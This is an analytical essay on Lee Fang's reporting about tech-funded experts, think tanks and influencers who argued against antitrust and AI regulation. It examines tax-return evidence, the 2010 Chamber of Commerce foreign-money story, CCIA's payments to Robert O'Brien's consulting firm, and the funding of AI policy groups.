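# Lee Fang's reporting on tech-funded think tanks and AI policy

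## Who Lee Fang is and how he traces money

Lee Fang is an American investigative journalist who writes about corporate influence on public policy. He repeatedly argues that former officials, academics, think tank staff and other experts who present themselves as independent often take money from companies with a stake in the policies under debate. Some of his reporting covers technology companies and billionaires, and the groups they fund to argue about tech regulation, national security and competition with China.

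Fang began as a blogger for ThinkProgress, a news site that belonged to the advocacy arm of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank. He left in 2011, wrote for Republic Report, a site about money in politics, and contributed to The Nation, a left-wing magazine. His book on the American right, *The Machine*, came out in 2013. The Intercept hired him in February 2015. His editor at The Nation said at the time that he covered how powerful industries use money and connections, at think tanks and media organisations as well as among lobbyists, to win policies that "further entrench their power". He left The Intercept in April 2023 and has since published mainly through his own Substack newsletter.

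### From the company to the expert

Money often passes through several organizations on its way from a company to an expert who gives policy advice. A company may pay dues to a trade association, a nonprofit that companies in one industry fund to represent their common interests, or it may endow a foundation. The association or foundation then pays a think tank or consulting firm, which pays the expert, who signs a letter to Congress, writes an op-ed or testifies at a hearing. A reporter who wants to connect the company to the expert needs a record of every payment, and these records vary widely in quality.

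The company's own payment is the hardest to document. American companies don't have to publish what they pay in dues, but some do so voluntarily, and reporters can collect those disclosures. Republic Report's *Revealed* (2012) did this for the US Chamber of Commerce, a very large business association with members from every industry, and found $1,648,750 from Dow Chemical, $225,000 from Intel and at least $141,000 a year from Microsoft. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, found $11 million in voluntary reports for 2012, only about 6% of the $188 million that the Chamber took in that year. The companies probably gave more than that, since several reported only the part of their dues that went to lobbying and politics. Chamber spokeswoman Blair Latoff Holmes defended the secrecy, arguing that activists want the names in order to target companies for "harassment and boycotts".

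The association's spending is easier to see, because most US nonprofits must file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and make it public. The accounting firm EY (2026) notes that a nonprofit must keep its three latest returns open to inspection at its offices even if it also posts them online. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024), a nonprofit that makes grants must list every US organisation that received more than $5,000 from it in the year, with the amount and the purpose. According to the IRS's *Form 990 Part VII*, it must also name the five highest-paid independent contractors that each received more than $100,000 from it.

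The grants schedule leaves out payments to contractors for work that mainly serves the filer's own needs, such as legal services or fundraising. A consulting firm therefore appears in the list of contractors, or may not be named at all if it was below the top five in pay or earned less than $100,000. This can hide payments to former officials, who often sell their advice through such firms, as Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, does. Reporters can still find large payments in the contractor lists. For the Center for Public Integrity's *Who needs lobbyists?*, they checked the lists of trade associations that had each spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2012 and found that the public relations company Edelman had earned $346.8 million from these associations, more than any other advertising or public relations firm.

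If the expert works for a think tank, its Form 990 lists the pay of its officers, directors and best-paid staff. A consulting firm is an ordinary business and files no such return, so its payments to the expert stay private. The letter, op-ed or testimony is public and carries the expert's name. The reporter checks it for disclosure, a statement telling readers or lawmakers who paid the person or group giving the advice.

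Two leaders of Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, published an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal against the economic positions of Elizabeth Warren and Bill de Blasio. The Nation's *Third Way Shares Consultant With Group Spending Big* reports that the magazine obtained Third Way's disclosure forms and found that the think tank relied on a lobbying firm, Peck, Madigan & Jones, to raise more than half a million dollars a year. The firm's largest client was the US Chamber of Commerce. Readers of the op-ed might have wanted to know of this connection, but a shared consultant is weaker evidence than a payment, and the forms did not show that the Chamber had given Third Way anything.

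### What the tax return hides

The main information missing from Form 990 is the names of donors. A nonprofit reports its larger contributors on an attachment, Schedule B. The usual threshold is $5,000, but many publicly supported charities have to list only donors who gave more than 2% of total contributions. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) gives the example of a charity with $700,000 in contributions, which can leave out someone who gave $11,000 because the cut-off is $14,000. Fees for services do not count as contributions, so a company that pays for a study as a service would not be listed there.

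For most nonprofits, the public can see the amounts on Schedule B but not the donors' names. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* confirms this and gives two main exceptions, private foundations and political organisations. Under a 2020 regulation, trade associations and most other nonprofits that are neither charities nor political organisations no longer have to give the names to the IRS either, though they must keep them on file and provide them if it asks. These rules allow what critics call dark-money groups, nonprofits that spend on politics or advocacy without having to name their donors.

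| Type of organisation | Must it report large donors' names to the IRS? | Can the public see the names? |
|---|---|---|
| Charity (the usual status of a think tank) | Yes | No |
| Trade association | Only on request | No |
| Private foundation | Yes | Yes |
| Political organisation under section 527 of the tax code | Yes | Yes |

A private foundation, typically funded by one family or company, files a different return, Form 990-PF. OpenGrants' *Finding and Qualifying Funding*, a guide for grant-seekers, explains that this form lists the foundation's contributors and each grant paid during the year, with the recipient's name, the purpose and the amount. A reporter therefore does better to start with the foundation's return, which names the think tank, than with the think tank's public return, which does not name the foundation. Gifts directly from a company have no matching entry, which is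 one reason foundation grants to AI policy groups are easier to trace than corporate gifts. When money passes through a trade association, it can usually be traced only as far as the association, because outsiders cannot tell which member's dues funded a particular grant.

### The Chamber of Commerce story of 2010

Fang encountered the problem of pooled dues early. On 5 October 2010, four weeks before the midterm elections, ThinkProgress published his article on foreign money at the US Chamber of Commerce. The text survives in a Truthout reprint, *Foreign-Funded “US” Chamber of Commerce Running Partisan Attack Ads*. The Chamber had promised to spend $75 million on the elections, mostly against Democrats. Fang alleged that it paid for its election advertisements from its general account, and that this account also received dues from foreign companies, some of them state-owned. American law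 bars foreign companies from spending on elections, directly or indirectly.

His evidence came mainly from the Chamber's own recruiting material. The Chamber ran "business councils" for trade with particular countries. The Bahrain council's membership form told applicants to send their dues directly to the Chamber, and foreign companies on its board each paid at least $10,000 a year. Members of the India council, including the State Bank of India, paid $7,500 to $15,000 or more. The article put the yearly total at well over $100,000 from Bahrain and well over $200,000 from India. It argued that even if the Chamber kept foreign money separate, money is "fungible," so foreign dues can free domestic dollars for advertising. Citing unnamed legal experts, it concluded that the Chamber was "likely skirting" the law.

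A second article followed within days. According to the Center for American Progress Action's *New Details in ThinkProgress Investigation Show Chamber Has Received At Least $885,000*, the India and Bahrain councils' documents showed that at least $885,000 came from more than 80 foreign companies. Raw Story (2010), which credited the follow-up to Fang, named the insurer AXA and the banks Credit Suisse and HSBC from his list.

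By then the story had become a campaign theme. President Barack Obama told a rally on 7 October that groups that took foreign money were spending huge sums on American elections. The Democratic National Committee ran a television advertisement with the words "It appears they've even taken secret foreign money". The activist group MoveOn.org stated as fact that foreign corporations were funding part of the $75 million.

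FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, examined the Democrats' version of the claim. In *Foreign Money?*, Brooks Jackson (2010) judged that it had "little basis in fact". The Chamber admitted taking foreign money but denied spending any of it on the advertisements, and nobody had produced evidence that it had. Jackson mainly criticized the politicians, but he also took the word "likely" in the original article as a sign that its author was speculating. When he updated the piece to include the $885,000, he still found no proof that the money had paid for the advertisements.

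The New York Times had made the same point on 8 October, when its reporter Eric Lichtblau wrote that the ThinkProgress article offered no evidence that anyone had used the overseas money in American campaigns. He also wrote that both liberal and conservative election lawyers saw little that was improper or even unusual in how the Chamber collected foreign dues. According to The Week's *Obama's foreign-cash allegation*, a Times editorial agreed with Fang that money is fungible and called for an investigation, while The Washington Post called Obama "utterly irresponsible" for accusing the Chamber without evidence.

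Fang's case was harder to make under the law than his article acknowledged. In a 1992 opinion about the American subsidiary of a Japanese company, the Federal Election Commission had said that such a company may give to state and local candidates if "a reasonable accounting method" shows that it has enough domestic money to cover the gift. Senator Al Franken, who asked the commission to investigate the Chamber, conceded in his letter that mixing foreign and domestic funds is not illegal in itself. The $885,000 in foreign income was less than half of one per cent of the Chamber's budget of about $200 million. That figure was a minimum, since it left out multinationals such as BP and Siemens as well as the Chamber's councils for Egypt, Brazil and Korea. Even so, on a crude reading of the test, foreign income would have had to exceed $125 million before the Chamber lacked enough domestic money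 for a $75 million campaign.

Still, the Chamber's spokeswoman, Tita Freeman, refused to describe the accounting to FactCheck.org. Trevor Potter, a former election commissioner, told Novak (2010), in *The Chamber and Foreign Contributions*, that the question was what the Chamber had done to keep foreign money out and whether that was sufficient. Farley (2010), in *President Barack Obama says foreign money coming in to the U.S. Chamber*, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quoted Dave Levinthal of the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks political money, calling the matter "unverifiable". Farley rated Obama's statement Half True because the Chamber did take foreign money but Obama had implied more than anyone could show.

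Fang stood by the story. "We've caught them collecting $885,000 from over 80 foreign companies," he told the International Business Times (Picard (2010), in *Chamber pressed on foreign contributions*), adding that the list was partial because the Chamber refused to name the funders of its advertisements. The Chamber used his own method against him, calling ThinkProgress a blog funded by George Soros, the billionaire investor. Fang acknowledged that Soros's foundation gave money to the Center for American Progress, but replied that the foundation also funded the right-wing Cato Institute and that Soros was an American citizen. His reply answers the legal charge about foreign money, but a reader who accepts Fang's general view of funders and think tanks has reason to ask about Soros's funding too.

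ThinkProgress' *Chamber's Latest Lie* made a better argument. It pointed out that the Chamber could have asked foreign companies to pay into a charity it ran, the Center for International Private Enterprise, which bought no political advertising. The Chamber had instead asked them to pay the entity that bought the advertisements. Picard reports that the Chamber said it spent the councils' money on its international programmes, but it offered no documents to prove this.

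Fang's documents established that foreign companies had paid the Chamber and that the payments went to the same legal entity that ran the campaign, but not what the payments bought. Because money is fungible, foreign dues left the Chamber more domestic money for advertising if it would have run its Bahrain and India councils even without those dues, but not if the councils existed only because foreign members paid for them. Fang did not have the internal budgets needed to tell which was true.

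Grants to think tanks raise the same difficulty, even when the tax return names both the funder and the recipient. The IRS asks for a specific description of each grant's purpose but gives "general support" as an example. Such an entry proves that a think tank received the money, but not whether the money changed what its experts wrote or went to people who already held the funder's view. To establish that, a reporter needs further evidence, such as a contract that specifies the work, correspondence about a draft, or a position that shifted after the first payment.

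## Former security officials paid while warning about China

*Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms* (Fang, 2024), published on 14 June 2024, reported that the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had paid at least $1,012,500 to American Global Strategies, a consulting firm that Robert O'Brien co-founded after serving as Donald Trump's national security adviser. CCIA is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. The evidence is firmer than in the Chamber story because a tax return lists the payer, the recipient and the amount. In a 2022 letter, O'Brien joined John Ratcliffe, a former director of national intelligence, and Brian Cavanaugh, a former White House security aide, in warning congressional leaders that two bills to limit the power of large tech companies would help China. The letter did not mention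 the payment.

### The two bills

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA) and the Open App Markets Act were antitrust bills, and neither regulated AI. AICOA followed a House inquiry into Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. It would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products, for example by ranking Amazon's own goods above a rival seller's. The Open App Markets Act dealt with app stores. Moore and Shaw explained for the news site Sludge that the two bills would have stopped Apple from favouring its own apps in its App Store and from requiring developers to use its payment system.

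Apple and Google had a lot to lose because they charge developers as much as 30% of each transaction. Fang puts their 2023 app store revenue at $23.7 billion and $13.5 billion, respectively. The bills set rules of conduct and would not have ordered any company to split, although opponents often spoke of "breaking up" the companies.

### What the officials wrote

The letter, *Maintaining America's Technology Edge Over China* (O'Brien, Kudlow, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2022), is public. It was addressed to Mitch McConnell and Kevin McCarthy, the Republican leaders in the Senate and House, on 14 June 2022, exactly two years before Fang's article. Its thirteen signers included the three whom Fang names, as well as Larry Kudlow, Trump's former chief economic adviser, and Christopher Miller, a former acting defence secretary.

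The signers argued that the bills would weaken American companies in AI, quantum computing and chipmaking while China was committing $1.4 trillion to achieve dominance by 2025. They also argued that if the law forced American platforms to open up to foreign rivals without enough safeguards, hostile governments and criminals would exploit the access. They conceded that the public had real grounds for concern about tech companies' ties to China, and that the companies had to reform. They wanted Congress to restrict or even ban Chinese competitors such as ByteDance, spend more on research and keep taxes and regulation light. They did not estimate how much the bills would reduce research, and they offered no evidence for their claim that new European rules had left Europe more exposed to cyberattacks.

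The letter identified every signer by a former government title and listed no current employers. Nothing in it indicated that O'Brien ran a consulting firm or that the firm had a client campaigning against the bills.

CCIA had been using the security argument for months. In January 2022, about two days before a Senate committee vote on AICOA, its *Senate Committee Offers Managers' Amendment, Presses On With Legislation* (2022) cited criticism from "more national security officials". The June letter went first to Fox Business, which covered it in *Former Trump advisers warn Big Tech breakups could make the US vulnerable*. CCIA promoted it the next day on its campaign site, Don't Break What Works, in *Ratcliffe, O'Brien, Kudlow warn S. 2992 could make the US vulnerable* (2022). That page introduced the signers as former White House advisers and named CCIA as the campaign's sponsor, but did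 not mention that CCIA was O'Brien's client. This supports Fang's complaint that the association presented O'Brien as a neutral expert.

The campaign page also made the letter's warning sound broader than it was. Like Fox Business, it quoted the signers as writing that "Government mandates will lead to more malign activity", but in the letter they had limited this warning to mandates that open platforms to foreign rivals "without sufficient safeguards".

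### What the tax returns show

Fang's figure for the payment is correct. Siviq's *American Global Strategies LLC*, a page that compiles the firm's appearances in nonprofit tax returns, lists the same $1,012,500 for 2022 and $900,000 for each of the next two years. ProPublica's *Computer And Communications Industry Association* gives the association's total spending up to 2023, and Siviq's *Computer and Communications Industry* adds 2024.

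| Year | CCIA's total spending | Paid to American Global Strategies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $12.6 million | None listed | – |
| 2022 | $83.2 million | $1,012,500 | 1.2% |
| 2023 | $18.1 million | $900,000 | 5.0% |
| 2024 | $24.4 million | $900,000 | 3.7% |

Fang puts CCIA's 2022 spending at $77 million, which would make the share paid to O'Brien's firm 1.3%. Either way, the firm received a very small part of what CCIA spent in the year of the campaign. CCIA spent much more on advertising. *Big Tech Has Spent $36 Million on Ads to Torpedo Antitrust Bill*, a press report reposted by the trade association NetChoice, says that CCIA alone had paid for more than $23 million of those ads.

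The payment could still have mattered to both sides despite being a small share. Television time is expensive and a letter costs almost nothing to write, so the fee is a poor measure of what a former national security adviser's name was worth to the campaign. The sum was more than twice the $449,134 that CCIA paid its president that year, and more than the $884,528 that, according to Siviq's *Hamilton Place Strategies*, CCIA paid that public affairs firm for "message development". Disclosure matters because of what the money might mean to the recipient. American Global Strategies does not publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether CCIA was a minor client or the one that kept the firm in business.

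CCIA gave the purpose of the payments as "policy consulting" in all three years, which could cover anything from drafting letters to private briefings on Chinese regulation. It doesn't use the label consistently. Its 2024 return lists only $138,671 for policy consulting in the breakdown of fees for outside services, though it paid O'Brien's firm $900,000 under that description. It probably recorded most of the money under another heading, such as strategic consulting. The payments continued after the two bills had expired, so the firm's work for CCIA can't have been only about them.

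Fang writes that tech lobbyists were paying the three officials "at the time" of the letter. The return gives one total for all of 2022, without dates, but the amounts make his account likely for O'Brien's firm. Later payments to the firm averaged $75,000 a month. If CCIA had hired the firm only after the letter, it would have had to pay more than $150,000 a month to reach the 2022 total.

The case is weaker for Ratcliffe. American Global Strategies (2022) announced on 29 June, fifteen days after the letter, that it had hired him as a senior adviser. In his *Public Financial Disclosure Report*, filed as nominee for director of the CIA, Ratcliffe (2024) dated his agreement with the firm to June 2022, without giving the day, and stated that the firm paid him by the project. He may have agreed to terms before he signed the letter, but there is no proof that he had received any of CCIA's money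 by then. American Global Strategies' *Newsroom* lists Cavanaugh and another signer, Allison Hooker, as senior vice presidents of the firm. If both already worked there in June 2022, the letter had at least three signers from a firm that CCIA was paying, one of whom Fang's account of the letter leaves out.

Ratcliffe's form also links payments to specific articles. A manufacturers' association paid him $3,000 for an op-ed titled "How US Patent Litigation Threatens National Security" and another $3,000 for a second piece on patents. CCIA's return is less specific evidence because it links a much larger sum only to a firm.

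Fang also goes slightly beyond the documents when he says the money came from "the tech giants". CCIA made the payments, and it has smaller members too. Contributions to the association rose from $10 million in 2021 to $80 million in 2022, just as the bills threatened its largest members. Those members are the most likely source of the money, but the public return does not name them.

American Global Strategies did not respond to Fang's request for comment. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, had defended the campaign while AICOA was still before Congress, calling the bill "one of the most radical policy proposals to regulate a leading sector" of the economy. His view of the bill explains why CCIA spent so much, but not why CCIA failed to mention its business relationship with O'Brien when it promoted the letter.

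### Other groups that took tech money

The security argument was meant for Republicans. To reach Democrats, Fang writes, tech giants paid LGBT, Black and Latino organisations to lobby against the bills, and these groups argued that large platforms benefit communities of color and that more competition online would increase hate speech. He credits this to "other reports" and doesn't name the organisations or the amounts in that passage, so the claim is much harder to check than the payment to O'Brien's firm, especially if the companies gave the money directly. Fang did find in CCIA's tax return that it also retained Global Strategy Group, a polling and consulting firm that advises the Democratic National Committee.

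Birnbaum documented a similar arrangement for Bloomberg in *Amazon secretly funds new coalition opposing tech regulation*. She reported that Amazon had given more than $1 million to the Competitiveness Coalition, a group led by former Republican senator Scott Brown that presented itself as a grassroots voice for taxpayers. Her evidence came from three people familiar with the group's funding, so readers can't check it themselves as they can Fang's figure.

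### Did the lobbying work?

Fang writes that the tactics "have so far paid off", because every major tech competition bill in Congress had failed over the previous four years. The House Judiciary Committee approved a version of AICOA in 2021. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved AICOA in January 2022 and the Open App Markets Act soon afterwards. Neither bill came to a vote in the full House or Senate, and both expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

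The June letter came too late to affect the committees, and it went to the leaders of the minority party, who did not control which bills reached the floor. Republican votes still mattered because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the letter could have done damage by making Republican support less certain. But there was no floor vote, so there is no roll call to compare with earlier promises of support.

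The bill also faced a shortage of firm votes, senators who wanted changes, and a crowded calendar before the midterm elections (Fortune, 2022). Schruers told the magazine that if supporters had the votes, "it wouldn't be a bill, it would be a law". His point is weaker than it sounds, because CCIA had spent the year trying to keep them from getting those votes.

Some of the doubts predated the letter. Alex Padilla, a Democratic senator from California, backed AICOA in committee in January but demanded "significant changes" before he would vote for it on the floor. The Nation's *Big Tech Is Making an Investment in Congress* reports that he received nearly $24,000 from large tech companies in the second half of 2021. But several of these companies are based in his state, which would give him reason to listen to them even without donations.

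Public Citizen's *Big Tech's Big Money Inside Game to Block Legislation* counted 603 lobbyist engagements by opponents of AICOA and 256 by supporters, and found that opponents had spent six times as much money. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that wanted the bill passed, and its count doesn't show whether the lobbying worked. CCIA seems to have claimed some success. Give Freely's *Computer And Communications Industry Association*, a charity-information site's summary of the association's 2022 return, credits its campaign with reducing the number of senators who co-sponsored AICOA in the following Congress. This is also weak evidence, because a trade association has good reason to tell its members that their money worked. The whole campaign, which included tens of millions of dollars in advertising, probably made the bills harder to pass, but nothing in the record isolates the effect of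 O'Brien's letter.

### Security experts without a known payment

The argument about China predates CCIA's reported payments to O'Brien's firm, which first appears in CCIA's returns in 2022. Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) describes a September 2021 letter in which twelve former security officials, including former defence secretary Leon Panetta and former intelligence director Dan Coats, made much the same argument in urging Congress to pause a package of antitrust bills.

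But these officials are not a clear example of unpaid experts. The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), an anti-monopoly nonprofit, replied within a month that the signers had "financial and other direct ties to Big Tech companies". It also disputed their reasoning, arguing that shielding monopolists from competition would turn them into state-supported national champions. A later letter on the website of ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, answered criticism of the companies' dealings with Beijing by saying that every American company doing business in China has to seek the favour of China's leaders.

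Stephen Moore, a former Trump adviser who did not sign the 2022 letter, told Fox Business that breaking up tech companies would "only benefit China", but he is an economist, not a security expert. The letter's other signers may be better evidence, since nine of the thirteen have no known tie to O'Brien's firm in 2022. Some of them may have believed what they signed, and O'Brien may have too. Determining whether the money changed his view would require knowing what he thought about antitrust before CCIA became a client.

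Not all conservatives who were worried about China agreed with O'Brien. *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* (Ellis and Frederick, 2022), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the companies had built their monopolies partly through dependence on China and were now using national security to protect them. This is an objection to O'Brien's argument, and it would hold even if nobody had paid him.

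### From antitrust to AI

The China argument connects this case to AI policy. According to that argument, limits on American tech companies slow them down while Chinese rivals catch up. It can be made against a safety rule for AI models as easily as against a rule about app stores. The 2022 signers already listed AI first among the research fields at risk.

CCIA has since lobbied on AI directly. In its 2024 return, reproduced by Siviq, the association reports urging congressional offices to take a light-touch approach to AI legislation. American Global Strategies was its highest-paid outside contractor that year. The firm now has a practice group for technology policy and AI, according to American Global Strategies (2025), and has taken on another signer of the 2022 letter, former ambassador Ed McMullen, as a senior adviser. This does not prove that O'Brien's firm advised CCIA on AI. The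 2024 return also lists a $150,000 grant to the George Mason University Foundation for "Educating Policymakers and Preserving American Tech Innovation and Leadership". That description is fuller than "policy consulting" but does not specify what policymakers would be told.

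## Tech money behind AI policy groups

Fang's evidence about O'Brien's firm concerns antitrust bills, so testing his argument on AI policy requires other people's reporting. The Intercept covered AI while he was on its staff, but the coverage dealt with a company's own business rather than with experts who take money while advising on policy. The Intercept (2019) reported that low-paid online workers had unknowingly helped Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone images. Later that year, it described Google employees' worries that the company was still indirectly helping military and police customers.

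A group can disclose its funding and still skew the debate, so each case below needs checking for both bias and secrecy.

### Eric Schmidt's commission and think tank

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive until 2011, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government on AI. In its reports of 2019 and 2021, he and the vice chairman, Robert Work, warned that China was a strategic competitor that used AI for repression. In October 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, to continue this work. Its stated mission is to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness. It hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including the executive director.

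The think tank openly presents itself as Schmidt's initiative, but *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, published in April 2024 by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, suggested that Chinese AI companies might also be funding it indirectly. The think tank is legally a programme of a nonprofit controlled by Schmidt and his wife. Tax filings show that in 2019, the year of the commission's first warnings, the nonprofit put nearly $17 million into Gaoling Feeder, a fund that collects investors' money and passes it to a larger fund run by the Chinese private equity firm Hillhouse Capital. According to the Tech Transparency Project, the larger fund's investments included Alibaba, Baidu and Tuya, all Chinese companies with AI products. The think tank declined to comment.

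Hillhouse denied the central point, with a spokesperson telling Quartz, "There are no Chinese AI companies in this portfolio at all." When Quartz asked whether this had also been true when Schmidt invested, the spokesperson at first gave no answer, then said that the fund had never had exposure to "any pure AI companies". This is a much narrower denial, because the fund could have held Alibaba, which is mainly an online retailer, and Baidu, which is best known for its search engine, without holding a "pure" AI company.

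The watchdog's case has weak points too. Its most damaging example is Yitu, whose facial recognition technology Chinese police use, but the watchdog lists Yitu among Hillhouse's other investments, not among those of the fund that received Schmidt's money. The idea that Chinese companies fund the think tank is also speculative. The nonprofit's latest tax return valued the stake at just over $16 million, slightly less than it had invested, so there is no sign of profits large enough to pay for much research.

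A bigger problem with using this case to support Fang is that the investment gave Schmidt a reason to go easy on China. If Congress had acted on his warnings by restricting Chinese AI companies, his foundation's shares could have lost value. He may have been less worried than he sounded, or he may have paid little attention to the investment. When Bloomberg found that another Schmidt foundation held shares in Alibaba and Tencent, his spokesperson said that an outside manager had chosen them.

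Schmidt's American investments are a more plausible source of bias. He invested in US AI companies while urging the government to spend more on AI, and he opposed early regulation. In December 2021 he asked, "Why don't we wait until something bad happens", arguing that rules would slow American companies while China pressed ahead. In 2023 he said that a proposed six-month pause in developing new AI models would "simply benefit China". Both positions suited American AI companies and their investors, but one would expect a former head of Google to hold them anyway.

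VentureBeat reported that two commissioners, Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, abstained from two chapters of the commission's 756-page final report because of perceived conflicts of interest. But abstaining from a chapter does little about a conflict that affects the whole subject, such as an interest in higher public spending on AI.

The watchdog's best evidence of misconduct concerns staff time. It used a freedom of information request to obtain emails from September 2019. In them, an employee of Schmidt's private venture fund asked the commission's staff whom he might meet about AI "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A research director replied that they would be "happy to help out". Federal rules bar such officials from using subordinates' working hours for private purposes. The emails don't show whom the staff recommended or whether the trip affected the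 commission's advice.

### Think tanks with a position on chips

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a clearer test of whether disclosed funding matters. CSET opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. CSET acknowledged the grant from the start, so Fang's complaint about secrecy does not apply.

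CSET researchers have supported export controls (government limits on selling certain goods abroad) on the technology used to make advanced chips. Ben Buchanan worked at CSET before joining the Biden White House, where he helped design the limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes a description of him as "one of the key architects" of these limits. It also reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls for national security reasons. The administration still rescinded the rule.

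Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, loses sales when the controls stop it from selling its best products in China, while American AI developers such as Anthropic gain if their Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so his money may have supported a policy that raised the value of his shares. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CSET can't have been an attempt to protect that investment, because it came two years before Anthropic existed. The stake could have affected later grants, but a donor who simply feared a Chinese lead in military AI would also have reason to support the controls.

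Critics have also objected to Open Philanthropy paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Fortune (2023) notes that many of the people Politico interviewed called the fellowships a conflict of interest, but that a 1970 law allows nonprofits to fund such posts. Some critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term dangers from AI and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. A fellow in a congressional office may help draft a bill, which is a more direct role than that of a grant-funded university centre, whose advice lawmakers can ignore.

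The Searchlight Institute, a Washington think tank that urges Democrats to move to the centre, fits Fang's complaint about secrecy better. According to Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026), its previously undisclosed board includes Simone Coxe, a major Democratic donor with a stake in Nvidia. The institute argues for lighter AI regulation and defends building data centres, which buy Nvidia's chips. This gives Coxe a financial interest in its advice, but does not show that she influenced what it published. Readers could still have used the information to decide how far to trust its work.

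### Paying influencers to warn about China

Some AI money pays for advertising rather than experts. Build American AI is an advocacy group that grew out of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the group would run advertisements in favour of federal rather than state regulation of AI. Unlike the super PAC, it does not have to name its donors.

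In 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that the group was paying social media influencers through a marketing agency called SM4. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large tech companies, reproduces much of Lorenz's evidence. SM4 had invited Lorenz to take part, and several other influencers confirmed receiving similar offers. Marketing agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. An SM4 employee said the client wanted influencers to say "why beating China is so important". One sample message warned that China might obtain "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs.

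This evidence links money to message more directly than the tax return Fang used against O'Brien, because here the sponsor supplied the words. Still, the two published posts Lorenz described were milder than the sample. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, talked about using AI to stay organised and said it was important to keep building it in the United States. Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood, told her 412,000 followers that America should invest in AI so that it leads in innovation and jobs. The lines quoted from their posts do not mention China. Both women labelled the posts as advertisements without naming the sponsor, and neither responded to WIRED.

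According to the Tech Oversight Project, a Republican operative answered WIRED's request for comment about the campaign, even though it was aimed at left-leaning audiences. OpenAI told WIRED that it had "no corporate affiliation" with Build American AI or Leading the Future and had given them no funding or other support, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. The Tech Oversight Project's headline nevertheless calls the network OpenAI-funded. The disagreement may be about whose money counts as OpenAI's, since its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the people behind the two groups. His involvement alone does not show that OpenAI directed the campaign, but he has an interest in AI regulation regardless of the company's denial.

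The influencer deals are a small part of a larger effort. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups before the 2026 midterm elections. It says the donors were copying the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily on elections and lobbying to fend off strict regulation.

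Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* found that the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, had spent $150,000 to $190,000 on Facebook advertisements between February and June. The advertisements repeatedly claimed that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States.

Other paid messages may have promoted the opposite position on trade with China. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers", people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, so it is uncertain whether they were paid for. Model Republic also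 has ties to The Midas Project, a critic of the industry. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, but that does not prove that the group paid for the posts about chips.

Anthropic uses warnings about China to support stricter controls, while Build American AI uses them to support lighter regulation. A reader who knows only that a speaker is worried about China therefore cannot tell which policy the speaker wants, let alone who is funding the speaker. Someone can also consistently fear Chinese AI and favour selling chips to China, for example by arguing that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

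### Does money change the advice?

Individual cases cannot show how common these practices are. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues for a June 2026 conference, takes a broader approach, listing 27 mechanisms that can lead to regulatory capture, which is when rules or regulators serve the industry they are meant to govern. The mechanisms include bribery, lobbying, funding research and "playing victim", which means complaining publicly about unfair rules.

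The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection its members had put together, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and discussed their disagreements. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and 11 articles contained none. In 49 articles it also found arguments it thought companies or governments were using to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest, including warnings about losing "the AI race".

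The numbers depend heavily on which articles the team chose and who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the team's own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. Before they discussed their answers, the two readers had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The team's definition of capture is also broader than that of many scholars, who use the term only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public. A company that complained about a badly written rule would count as "playing victim" even if its complaint was justified and regulators ignored it.

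The study usefully catalogues tactics but cannot show that they work. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not address whether the tactics correlate with regulatory outcomes or affect them. They also did not compare paid experts with similar experts who took no industry money, which a test of Fang's claim would require.

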